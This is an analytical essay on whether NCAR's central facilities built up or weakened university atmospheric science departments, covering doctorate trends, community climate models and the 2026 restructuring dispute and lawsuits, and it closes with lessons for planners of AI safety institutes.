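Some of that growth looks large because the starting numbers were small. Universities had awarded only 60 doctorates in ocean sciences in the forty years before 1960, and a field that goes from 12 doctorates a year to 24 has doubled by adding only 12. Physics added about 790 doctorates a year between 1960–64 and 1970–74 and atmospheric science added 40, but atmospheric science grew by a higher percentage. All three small fields in the table grew faster than the two large ones, which suggests that starting small accounts for much of the apparent success.

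A low base can't fully explain oceanography's faster growth, because oceanography started behind atmospheric science and finished ahead, with 366 doctorates to 307 in 1970–74. Its yearly output grew by 61 doctorates, compared with 40 for atmospheric science. Evidently, a small environmental science could expand very fast in the 1960s without one central laboratory.

I don't think the table shows that atmospheric science would have done as well as oceanography with the same arrangement, as the critics would like to say. It implies that NCAR reduced the field's output by 67 doctorates a year, which is more than the field's entire output at the time. That number assumes that meteorology would have matched the growth of a science that hardly existed in American graduate schools in 1960. Oceanography may also have received a larger increase in federal money, in which case the difference would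 not be evidence about how the two fields were organized.

The figures for the 1970s are somewhat more favorable to NCAR. Between 1970–74 and 1975–79, doctorates fell by 29 percent in physics and 3 percent in geology but grew by 22 percent in atmospheric science. By then NCAR, founded in 1960, would have had time to influence students from the beginning of their training. But the new headings may have added some people to the count, and ocean sciences grew faster, by 49 percent. The National Science Foundation's *Field Choices and Demographic Characteristics of Doctorate Recipients* links the decline in the physical sciences, including physics, to deep cuts in the country's space and energy programs. Meanwhile, public concern about air pollution was creating new work in atmospheric chemistry.

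### Students before the doctorate

Supporters hoped that NCAR would draw undergraduates into the field. NSF's tables, which count bachelor's degrees in atmospheric science from 1966 on, show a rise from 184 that year to 232 in 1970, or 26 percent. Over the same years, bachelor's degrees rose by 54 percent in all of science and engineering and nearly doubled in the earth sciences.

The trend reversed after 1970. Atmospheric science had 365 bachelor's graduates in 1976, 57 percent more than in 1970, while the number in science and engineering as a whole grew by 9 percent. High school students may have taken a decade to learn about careers at NCAR, but the environmental movement is at least as good an explanation for the growth.

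These figures don't rule out the outcome supporters hoped for, because physics and mathematics majors who switched to atmospheric science in graduate school would not appear among the field's bachelor's degrees. Doctorates in the field grew by 62 percent between 1966 and 1970, much faster than bachelor's degrees. That would be expected if more of the doctoral students were coming from other fields, but it doesn't show that NCAR attracted them.

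### Other causes of the growth

Some other causes affected every science. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for graduate fellowships. A student who started a doctorate on one of these fellowships in 1959 could have finished by 1963, so their timing fits the early doubling better than NCAR's does. NSF's history also attributes much of the growth in doctorates earned by men from the 1960s to the early 1970s to new and larger federal fellowship programs.

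A comparison with physics removes the effect of fellowships only if they helped both fields in proportion to their size, which is doubtful. Meteorologists had won almost none of NSF's fellowships in the 1950s, so the same percentage increase for every field would have changed little for them. But a dozen extra fellowships could have greatly increased the number of doctorates in a field that awarded 10 a year, while making little difference in physics.

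The draft also affected doctorates in all the sciences. During part of the Vietnam War, graduate students could defer military service, which gave young men a strong reason to begin a doctorate and stay in it. Men earned 218 of the 224 atmospheric doctorates awarded in 1966–70. The government ended most of these deferments in 1968, and atmospheric doctorates fell from 78 in 1972 to 45 in 1975, about when the smaller entering classes would have finished. But geology doctorates, almost as large a share of which went to men, stayed level over those three years, so the draft was probably not the only reason for the fall.

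Causes that affected mainly atmospheric science are harder to separate from NCAR's effect, because a comparison with physics doesn't control for them. Weather satellites, which arrived in the same year as NCAR, gave the field much new data and made it look like part of the space age. Any students they attracted would have finished at about the same time as those attracted by NCAR, so the time lag can't be used to distinguish the two effects.

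NSF's program for weather modification, the attempt to make rain or suppress hail by seeding clouds, probably supported some graduate students too.

Military money had supported the field for longer and was probably more important. The National Academies committee noted that the Air Force helped pay for the 1963 paper in which Edward Lorenz, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced chaos theory. A professor with an Air Force contract could take on a doctoral student whether or not the National Center for Atmospheric Research existed.

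NSF grants to university scientists are the most serious alternative to NCAR as an explanation for the rise in doctorates. They began to spread to many more universities in 1958, two years before NCAR opened. Grants commonly pay for graduate assistants, so they could have raised the number of doctorates directly, with a lag of a few years. That would produce a rise beginning in the early 1960s and continuing through the decade, as the figures show. NCAR could at most have influenced the later part of that rise.

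National totals can't separate these causes, because too many of them began between 1957 and 1960 and the field was so small that a few good departments could change its growth rate. Yearly doctorate counts for each university would be a better test. If the center was helping departments train PhDs, doctorates should have grown faster at departments that sent students to Boulder or used the center's aircraft and computer than at similar departments that didn't, after adjusting for grant size. If it was taking their professors, the departments that lost people should have fallen behind in the mid-1960s.

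## Whether departments gained capacity or became dependent on the center

Most departments have gained tools from NCAR that they could not have built, and they now rely on the center to maintain them. This reliance hurt a university only if it would otherwise have built and maintained its own tools. Perhaps half a dozen universities would have done so for large climate models. Counts of doctorates don't distinguish students who write new models from those who run NCAR's.

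### The Community Climate Model

A community model is a computer model that a center maintains and gives freely to outside scientists. NCAR's Community Climate Model simulated the global atmosphere. Such a model divides the air into a grid of boxes, calculates how the wind, temperature and moisture in each box change over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it has covered months or years. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modelers must write approximate rules for them.

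According to Physics Today, three American groups led this modeling work in the 1960s, at NCAR, UCLA, and the Weather Bureau's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. Each group had to keep its programmers if it wanted to keep its model, because institutions were buying new computers every three to five years and someone had to rewrite the model for each new machine.

NCAR had released three major global models by 1980. It gave away the code and user manuals for the Community Climate Model, and as departments got better computers, professors began to test their own ideas with it. If a professor thinks that dry soil in spring makes the following summer hotter, a student can run the model once unchanged and once with drier soil, then compare the two summers. Without an existing model, the student would probably spend the whole doctorate writing one.

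Professors can also change the model itself. Someone with a better rule for simulating clouds can replace NCAR's without changing the rest of the code. Faculty at UW–Madison describe the center's models as developed jointly with scientists around the country, so departments have helped build the models as well as used them.

An ordinary NSF grant, which averaged $127,000 a year in the early 2000s, would not have paid for building a model. According to the National Academies committee, a professor normally spent it on up to two months of summer salary, support for students, and expenses such as travel, computing and publication charges, plus the university's overheads. That left no obvious room for a programmer's salary. When NSF paid a group led by Boston University to build a complete model of space weather, starting in 2002, it gave them $4 million a year, about 31 times the average grant.

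Grants may have been this small partly because NCAR existed. If NSF had expected professors to supply their own models, it would have had to make fewer, larger awards, and small departments would probably have won very few of them.

### Which universities lost the skill

Because NCAR had programmers, a university lab didn't need a software engineer. Physics Today counts this as one of the center's successes, but a critic could cite it as evidence of harm. Students at such a university learn to run a model and interpret the results, but nobody there can teach them to build one. A professor whose idea requires a change deep in the code has to learn the code or persuade NCAR's staff to help. When many departments use one model, a mistake in how it simulates clouds can affect a lot of papers.

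By concentrating its money in a few places, NSF avoided paying half a dozen or more university labs to build basic models. If it would otherwise have funded about that many, a few strong departments lost the skill to build models, while a much larger number gained access to a model they would not have had. A good university could do the work in the 1960s, since UCLA was one of the three leaders.

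A university department may no longer be able to build a comparable climate model on its own. In February 2026, 53 faculty and scientists at UW–Madison told NSF that no academic institution could ever reproduce NCAR's modeling team. The claim is plausible, although they were defending the center and had reason to stress it. NCAR's current model, the Community Earth System Model, simulates the oceans, land and atmospheric chemistry as well as the atmosphere itself, and extends up to the ionosphere. Most universities that had a climate model in 1970 would probably have given it up as models grew, with or without NCAR. They might then have relied on the Weather Bureau's laboratory, which had to meet its own agency's needs.

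Some universities kept building their own models. In 2006 NSF awarded Colorado State $19 million over five years to improve how climate models represent clouds, and the project started from prototypes by the university's own researchers. The Boston University project involved groups at eight universities, along with government laboratories and companies. NSF gave both projects far more than a normal grant, which suggests that universities lacked money at least as much as skill.

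NCAR's free code also limits how dependent a university department can become. If NCAR closed, professors could keep running the latest version of its models. About a decade ago the Department of Energy used the architecture of NCAR's Community Earth System Model to start its own climate model, which won the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, in 2023. But the agency runs the world's fastest supercomputers, while a university would have the code without the staff who maintain it.

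*Response to NSF Dear Colleague Letter* (2026), from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the work of maintaining the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), which NCAR develops with several partners. Staff have to keep testing the code, track its versions, write documentation, check the science and support users. If they stopped, departments would notice little in the first year, but eventually the code would no longer suit new computers or include recent research.

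### Aircraft and field instruments

Thousands of people can run the same model at once, but departments have to compete for flights because an aircraft can be in only one place at a time. This gives them more reason to keep their own instruments.

Many universities have developed or acquired their own instruments. The National Academies committee credited NSF's grants with helping them do so, and Colorado State's radar and Wyoming's research plane were still running at the time of its review. In late 2003 NSF began paying $1.5 million to $2 million a year for a center led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst to design a new observing system, made up of networks of many small sensors that could observe weather in finer detail.

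NCAR still did a lot of instrument building itself. Between 1966 and 1974 it developed the modern dropsonde, an instrument that scientists drop from aircraft to measure conditions inside storms, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its Earth Observing Laboratory helps plan field campaigns and operates NCAR's instruments during them. A student on one of these campaigns gets data that no department could have collected alone, but may never have to calibrate or repair an instrument. Other students don't go into the field and instead use NCAR's archive of data from more than 400 campaigns.

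On this evidence, departments gave up less skill in instruments than in modeling. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from universities that won money for their projects and leaves out departments that had closed their workshops.

### What the usage figures measure

The visitor and WRF figures below come from UCAR, as reported in *Physics Today*. The computing figure comes from the *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* that the US District Court for the District of Colorado issued in June 2026 in UCAR's lawsuit against NSF.

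| Service | Latest count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to NCAR, fiscal 2025 | More than 600 people from 165 institutions in 37 states and 23 countries | How long they stayed and what they learned |
| Supercomputing center in Wyoming, one year | 3,752 researchers from more than 400 public and private institutions | How much of the work they could have done elsewhere |
| WRF | 39,000 registered users worldwide | How many still use it, and how many work at universities |

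At least 270 institutions outside UCAR's 129 member universities used the supercomputer. Some must be companies and government agencies, but others are probably universities with no vote on how UCAR runs the center.

None of these figures can distinguish a gain in capacity from dependence. Two departments could each have nine users, even if one could run its experiments more slowly at home and the other had no way to do its research without NCAR's computer. When NSF asked how it should judge a restructured center, UW–Madison's faculty suggested measuring community engagement, use of facilities and scientific progress. Those measures would have the same gap, because a department that couldn't work without NCAR would be counted as a heavy user.

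NCAR's contribution to university faculties has been fairly small. UCAR's figures imply that the Advanced Study Program made about ten postdoctoral appointments a year over the center's first fifty years, and that about two of each year's appointees became professors, not counting any who had retired by 2010. NSF's atmospheric grants supported an average of 570 graduate students a year in the decade before the National Academies review, more than half of those enrolled in atmospheric science departments. NCAR's postdocs may have been unusually strong candidates for faculty jobs, but grants to the departments did much more to train the people who applied for those jobs.

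UW–Madison's faculty give a larger number, writing that hundreds of students and postdocs a year take part in fellowships, internships, summer schools, field campaigns and conferences at NCAR and UCAR. That number includes people who only attend a conference, and a few days at a conference helps a student but rarely determines whether they become a professor.

### The plan to break up the center

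On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR and move any vital activities elsewhere. His staff had drafted a plan a month earlier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up*, they proposed to spin off the supercomputer and two aircraft and have NCAR work on weather rather than climate modeling.

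In a letter published on 23 January 2026, NSF asked scientists whether anyone else duplicated NCAR's work, what new ways of observing the atmosphere people were neglecting, who else might manage the center, and how to measure its performance. Responses were due by 13 March. NSF was handling the supercomputer and the aircraft separately. Eos, a science news magazine, reported that the bidders included the University of Oklahoma and Lynker, a company that works for NOAA. At NSF's request, the University of Wyoming was going to propose taking over the supercomputer.

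NSF received about 2,500 replies, totaling nearly 4,000 pages. UCAR's lawyers said that the replies were overwhelmingly against restructuring and that most arrived after 12 February, when NSF told NCAR that it had decided to transfer the supercomputer. At a meeting in March, UCAR's leaders asked an NSF program director for the reason and were told, "Because NSF has said so."

On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson blocked the transfer while UCAR's lawsuit continues. NSF's lawyers had argued that the agency had not made a final decision. Jackson found that it had, and that it had probably broken the law by giving no explanation and deciding before considering the replies. Because the ruling concerns how NSF made its decision, Jackson did not have to settle whether universities could manage without NCAR. The order protects only the supercomputer.

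The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued on 20 August to stop the government from ending NCAR's climate research and closing its headquarters, the Mesa Laboratory. Colorado had already filed a broader suit. NCAR was still operating that week, according to Inside Climate News' *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*. Even if the plaintiffs win, NSF will have to decide again who should run the center when its agreement with UCAR expires on 30 September 2028.

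NCAR relied on NSF alone for routine funding, as Walter Orr Roberts had wanted, and this served it fairly well for sixty years. But it also meant one decision in Washington could threaten the models, computer and aircraft that hundreds of institutions share. If universities had separate models and instruments, the government would also have had to cut their grants to do as much damage.

### Why universities defended NCAR

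Universities might oppose the breakup because they value NCAR, because they can't do their work without it, or because they expect its funding to disappear. All three motives are probably present, and they are hard to tell apart using only public letters.

UW–Madison's letter is the best evidence of dependence. Its faculty told NSF that the university had no interest in managing any of the center's assets, and that moving even one component elsewhere would hold back research. If they had merely liked having NCAR, they might have offered to run part of it or said which parts they could do without. Wisconsin's department is twelve years older than NCAR and once managed without it, but has since organized much of its research and teaching around the center's models, computing and field programs. Replacing them all at once would be very hard. This dependence does not mean that the department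 would be weaker today if it had never had them.

Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton told Inside Climate News that the community climate model is one of NCAR's most important products because it makes climate modeling easier for scientists anywhere. His argument applies most strongly to scientists at places with fewer resources than Princeton.

Oklahoma and Wyoming took a different position from Wisconsin. The University of Wyoming filed a brief asking the court not to block the transfer, and argued that UCAR's contracts could pass to the university. It had helped plan the supercomputing center, which opened in 2012, and its agreement with UCAR named the university as a possible future owner. Oklahoma belongs to UCAR, so at least one member was bidding for part of the consortium's own center. Both universities may have hoped for money and prestige, and may also have thought that a breakup was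 coming anyway and that it was better for the parts to go to a university than to a contractor.

The universities' defense of NCAR is strong evidence that they expect to be worse off without it, but poor evidence that they prefer a center to grants. Nobody has offered them a choice between NCAR and the same money in grants, which is the choice that would matter most for crowding out. NSF asked who should run the center's parts and how. The budget office wanted NCAR's climate modeling to stop, so professors had good reason to expect its funding to leave the field. A department that would gladly have exchanged NCAR for larger grants in 1965 could still have defended it in 2026, when it would have received nothing in return.

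### The people who have left

Staff departures show more directly what outside scientists depend on. UCAR told the US District Court for the District of Colorado that eight people left NCAR's computing laboratory between December and April. Another 16 had left other laboratories and facilities since the end of January, and nine had resigned from UCAR's Community Programs division. At least four of the eight, and some of the others, cited the center's uncertain future as a reason for leaving.

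These 33 departures are a fairly small number. The 24 from the laboratories and facilities make up about 3 percent of NCAR's staff, and some of them would have left in any year. UCAR also had to convince the judge that it was suffering serious harm, so it had good reason to count departures carefully.

UCAR said that three vacancies in the group that helps scientists use the supercomputer had made support much worse for users. It expected each of its recent vacancies to take between six months and three years to fill, including training. If three vacancies can disrupt a service with more than 3,700 users, those users depend on NCAR's specialists as well as its machines. A department building the same expertise from nothing would presumably need longer than UCAR needs to replace one person.

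UCAR's figures cover the reasons people gave for leaving but not where they went. A scientist who leaves NCAR for a faculty job, as Aksel Wiin-Nielsen and Roger Pielke Jr. did, strengthens a university even as NCAR shrinks, while one who leaves the field is a loss to both. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*, described staff fleeing, equipment up for sale and important projects on hold. A dozen scientists at Colorado's research centers spoke to AFP of young researchers leaving the area, according to The Standard's *In Colorado Trump cuts to climate research take toll*. Some may have found university posts elsewhere. The system administrators and engineers who ran the supercomputer are less likely to have done so, since few departments have jobs for them.

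## What the case can tell planners of central AI safety institutes

Judging by NCAR's history, a large central AI safety institute could probably strengthen university research if it shared computing and access to companies' models while university grants kept growing. But that history is a poor guide to whether the institute would leave university departments short of researchers, because the universities' main rivals for AI researchers are now companies that pay far more than any public laboratory.

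### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Several plans for a central institute are named after CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank ICFG, argues that competing in large AI models takes more money than any single European actor has. The meteorology chairmen argued much the same about research aircraft. ICFG asks for €35 billion and wants trustworthy AI to be the institute's core mission, with several separate lines of research. It also expects building Europe's own models to attract top talent, much as the Academy's committee hoped its institute would attract physicists and chemists.

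*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a new lab would stay two or three generations behind the companies unless they paused, and that a center without enforcement powers wouldn't change companies' incentives. These are serious objections to an institute meant to compete with companies or restrain them, but they matter less for one meant to help universities. A professor could do a lot with a model two generations old if the institute released its code and training data, which the leading companies rarely do. NCAR's climate models were useful to departments largely because professors could change them.

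The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a CERN for AI but thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan. The meteorologists had a detailed plan within a year of forming their committee, and it even specified the number of photochemists. Some of their numbers were wrong, but anyone can now check what they promised the departments. If a planner says only that an institute will "support academia", no one can check that promise.

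Others want to spread the money. The European Commission's scientific advisers have proposed a distributed institute, EDIRAS, which SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts with ICFG's centralized one. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. OpenAI also hires AI researchers, and university grants threaten its recruiting less than a rich public institute would. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should take on work too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders. That is a good reason to fund universities rather than companies, but not to prefer them to a public institute,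 which has no shareholders either.

Even a decentralized program can move people off campus. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns against concentrating computing and talent. It offers grants, offices and computing in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects whose members want to be there in person.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, which also argues against starting from one center, divides technical AI safety research among large AI companies, smaller research organizations and independent researchers. Leaving out universities understates their role, but it points to a real difference from meteorology, where 17 universities already did most of the basic research when the chairmen began planning. If few universities have an established safety group, a center has less to take from them. Any harm would more likely be that new groups never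 start, and that kind of loss is the hardest to find in the NCAR record.

### What the existing institutes do for universities

Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that several countries have AI safety institutes but no global institution coordinates the research. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It has more than 100 technical staff. The Blue Book's plan for NCAR included 108 scientists. The table compares the institute's funding with some other public funding for AI research. The amounts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

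| Program | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, government backing as of May 2026 | £360 million | The institute |
| Addition announced in October 2026 | £120 million | The institute |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 outside projects |
| Two British university labs | Up to £60 million | Oxford and University College London |
| British public AI research strategy, over four years | £1.6 billion | Many recipients, including the two labs |
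| US center, per year | $10 million | The center |

The first figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and the second from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The British institute also gives grants, which NCAR's planners had wanted their center to avoid. Its largest program pays for research on alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, companies and charities share the cost, and OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million.

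Researchers at 466 institutions submitted more than 800 applications, and fewer than one in thirteen won a grant. The institute and its partners shortlisted 101 applications but did not fund 41 of them. Funding those 41 at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost roughly £18 million, or 15 percent of the institute's new £120 million. Some presumably failed the expert review for good reasons, but money still seems to be a tighter limit here than it was in meteorology in 1958, when Paul Klopsteg of NSF was waiting for good proposals.

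The program has also brought in people from other fields without moving them to a new institution. Its grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. A grant is apparently enough to attract some outsiders, although the Blue Book assumed that attracting them on any scale would take a laboratory with jobs to offer.

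The money is less certain to last. The AI Security Institute first said that a second round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can't safely take on a doctoral student with money that may run out in a year, which is why the chairmen of 1958 asked for contracts of at least three years.

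A smaller program, the Challenge Fund, offers academic and nonprofit researchers £50,000 to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that would not happen without the money. This applies the counterfactual question from the NCAR case to each project in advance, though applicants have a strong incentive to say that their research depends on the grant.

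British universities have other sources of funding. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, increased its planned AI labs from one to two and raised the total from £40 million to as much as £60 million. Saran (2026) reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that the government recognizes it can't match the big technology companies on cash and computing. Each lab starts with about £8 million, and £2 million per lab is set aside for at least ten doctoral students, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. UKRI is also paying for 20 new research fellows, whose subjects range from personalized medicine to nuclear safety (UKRI, 2026).

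The institute looks too small next to £1.6 billion to crowd out British AI research in general. It could still dominate safety research, since most of the other money isn't for it.

The American center is much weaker than its British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its annual funding at about an eighth of the British center's. The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million in funding for 2026, including part of a loan, and estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it.

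Very little of that would reach a university. IFP budgets contracts and grants at 10 percent of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing at 8 percent. By that formula, about $71 million of the $84 million would pay for the center's own staff and overheads, while all outside contractors and grantees would share about $7 million. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, the center could hire close to 200 people. This budget is sensible for a testing agency, but it can't be justified as a way to build up university research.

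Congress has not decided how much funding the center should get. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know what the center would need.

For shared computing, the obvious American model is the National AI Research Resource, which NSF launched as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers time on computers provided by agencies and companies. It resembles what the National Science Board preferred to a full NCAR, which was a small group to manage facilities. A program like this can hardly draw professors away from departments, because it doesn't need to hire a large research staff.

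### Where an institute's staff would come from

Companies were hiring AI professors long before governments set up safety institutes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. Startups are an indirect measure of what a university has lost, but the study does measure how departures affected students, and the evidence on NCAR includes nothing comparable.

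More recent work mostly doesn't count professors who left. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 percent of new AI doctorates go directly into industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls the migration of AI researchers well documented, citing Jurowetzki and colleagues, and gives companies' computing power as one reason for it. It also reports that 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), experts say faculty are hard to hire because universities compete with each other as well as with companies. None of these findings can show whether departures have sped up since 2018.

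As a rough estimate from the 70 percent figure, if an institute hired ten typical new PhDs, about seven would otherwise have gone to companies, and universities would have lost at most three. Much of the best AI talent is already outside the universities, whereas NCAR's outside pool, the government's meteorologists, included few people with doctorates.

Some evidence suggests that the British institute recruits from that pool. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led a team at OpenAI. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that the head of its red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses) joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Universities did not obviously lose anything through these hires.

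But people who accept much lower pay for public work aren't typical. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000 a year, a small fraction of what the companies offer but more than most British professors earn. Such pay will attract researchers who care about the problem more than the money, and they are the people most likely to consider a university post. The institute says its staff include former academics. The share of recruits who would otherwise have worked at universities could therefore be well above three in ten. A list of each recruit's previous job and best alternative offer would measure that share far better than any national statistic.

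Where the institute's staff go next also matters. Some describe their work as a "tour of duty", but unlike the visitors NCAR's planners had in mind, they may not go on to a university. A researcher who spends two years in government and then returns to a company doesn't harm universities, but does them little good unless they taught or worked with professors during those two years.

Robert Fleagle remembered UCAR having a rule against recruiting directly from faculties. Such a rule would protect university departments less today, because a professor whom the institute had to turn away could still go to a company. The rule might even make things worse for the departments, if the institute would have let the professor keep a part-time university post and the company would not.

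Grants can make up for some of the losses. Britain's two new labs have set aside £200,000 or less per doctoral student. At that rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for at least 135 students, more than the 100 or so technical staff that the institute says it has hired. A new student can't replace an experienced researcher, and the project also pays for much besides students, some of it outside universities. But the comparison suggests that an institute of this size could give universities more than it takes if it keeps making grants on this scale.

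### What would have to hold for the lesson to carry over

| Condition | At NCAR | At AI institutes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The center has something departments can't get | Aircraft, large computers and the staff to run them | Early access to companies' models, and large-scale computing |
| University researchers can use it | Free models, visiting posts and shared flights | Only in part, because much of the work is private |
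| University grants grow alongside it | Probably, in the early years | Plausible in Britain, doubtful in the United States |
| Universities can object from inside | They appointed the trustees | Governments run the British and American institutes |
| Early losses have time to pay off | Decades | Possibly a few years |

The first condition clearly holds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. A single university would have had little chance of getting the same access.

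It is much less clear whether professors benefit from this access. The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, often for good reason. For example, it would be dangerous to publish a method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot. NCAR helped departments most by giving things away, and an institute can't do that with its best data and methods if it has to keep them secret. Visiting posts for professors with security clearance would help a few people, but many more would benefit from computing time and from testing tools that are safe to release.

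Money is a bigger worry in the United States. NCAR started while NSF's budget was growing fast, but Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Universities might not be the first to lose money to a bigger safety center, though. IFP suggests moving money from other work at the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. A center that drew on NSF's budget would threaten university grants much more directly.

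University control is the condition planners could most easily copy, but NCAR's example is mixed because its trustees also used their power to approve a strong resident staff. Without seats on a board, professors can only complain from outside. Staff at the American AI center now report informally to a White House office, which gives universities even less influence. The center also shows how exposed a single institution can be, since officials hired and fired a director within days in April and the next one left after a few months.

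The last condition may be the hardest to meet. NCAR took about twenty years to release its first three global models. Someone who expects AI to become much more powerful within five years can't dismiss a few years of weaker university research as a minor loss. The same urgency is a reason to want an institute quickly, so it doesn't settle the choice, but it counts against designs that would be slow to benefit universities.

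AI systems may also change what universities lack. The British institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need. Such models can probably also do much of the programming that departments once depended on NCAR for. A professor with enough computing might then not need a center's engineers.

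If a grant can buy AI labor by the hour, one of the oldest arguments on each side would be weaker. Supporters of a center could rely less heavily on the case for pooling technical staff, and critics could no longer argue that money is slow to produce more research. The departments' most serious losses might then be in computing and access to the strongest models. An institute that kept both for its own staff could hold back university research even if it hired no professors.
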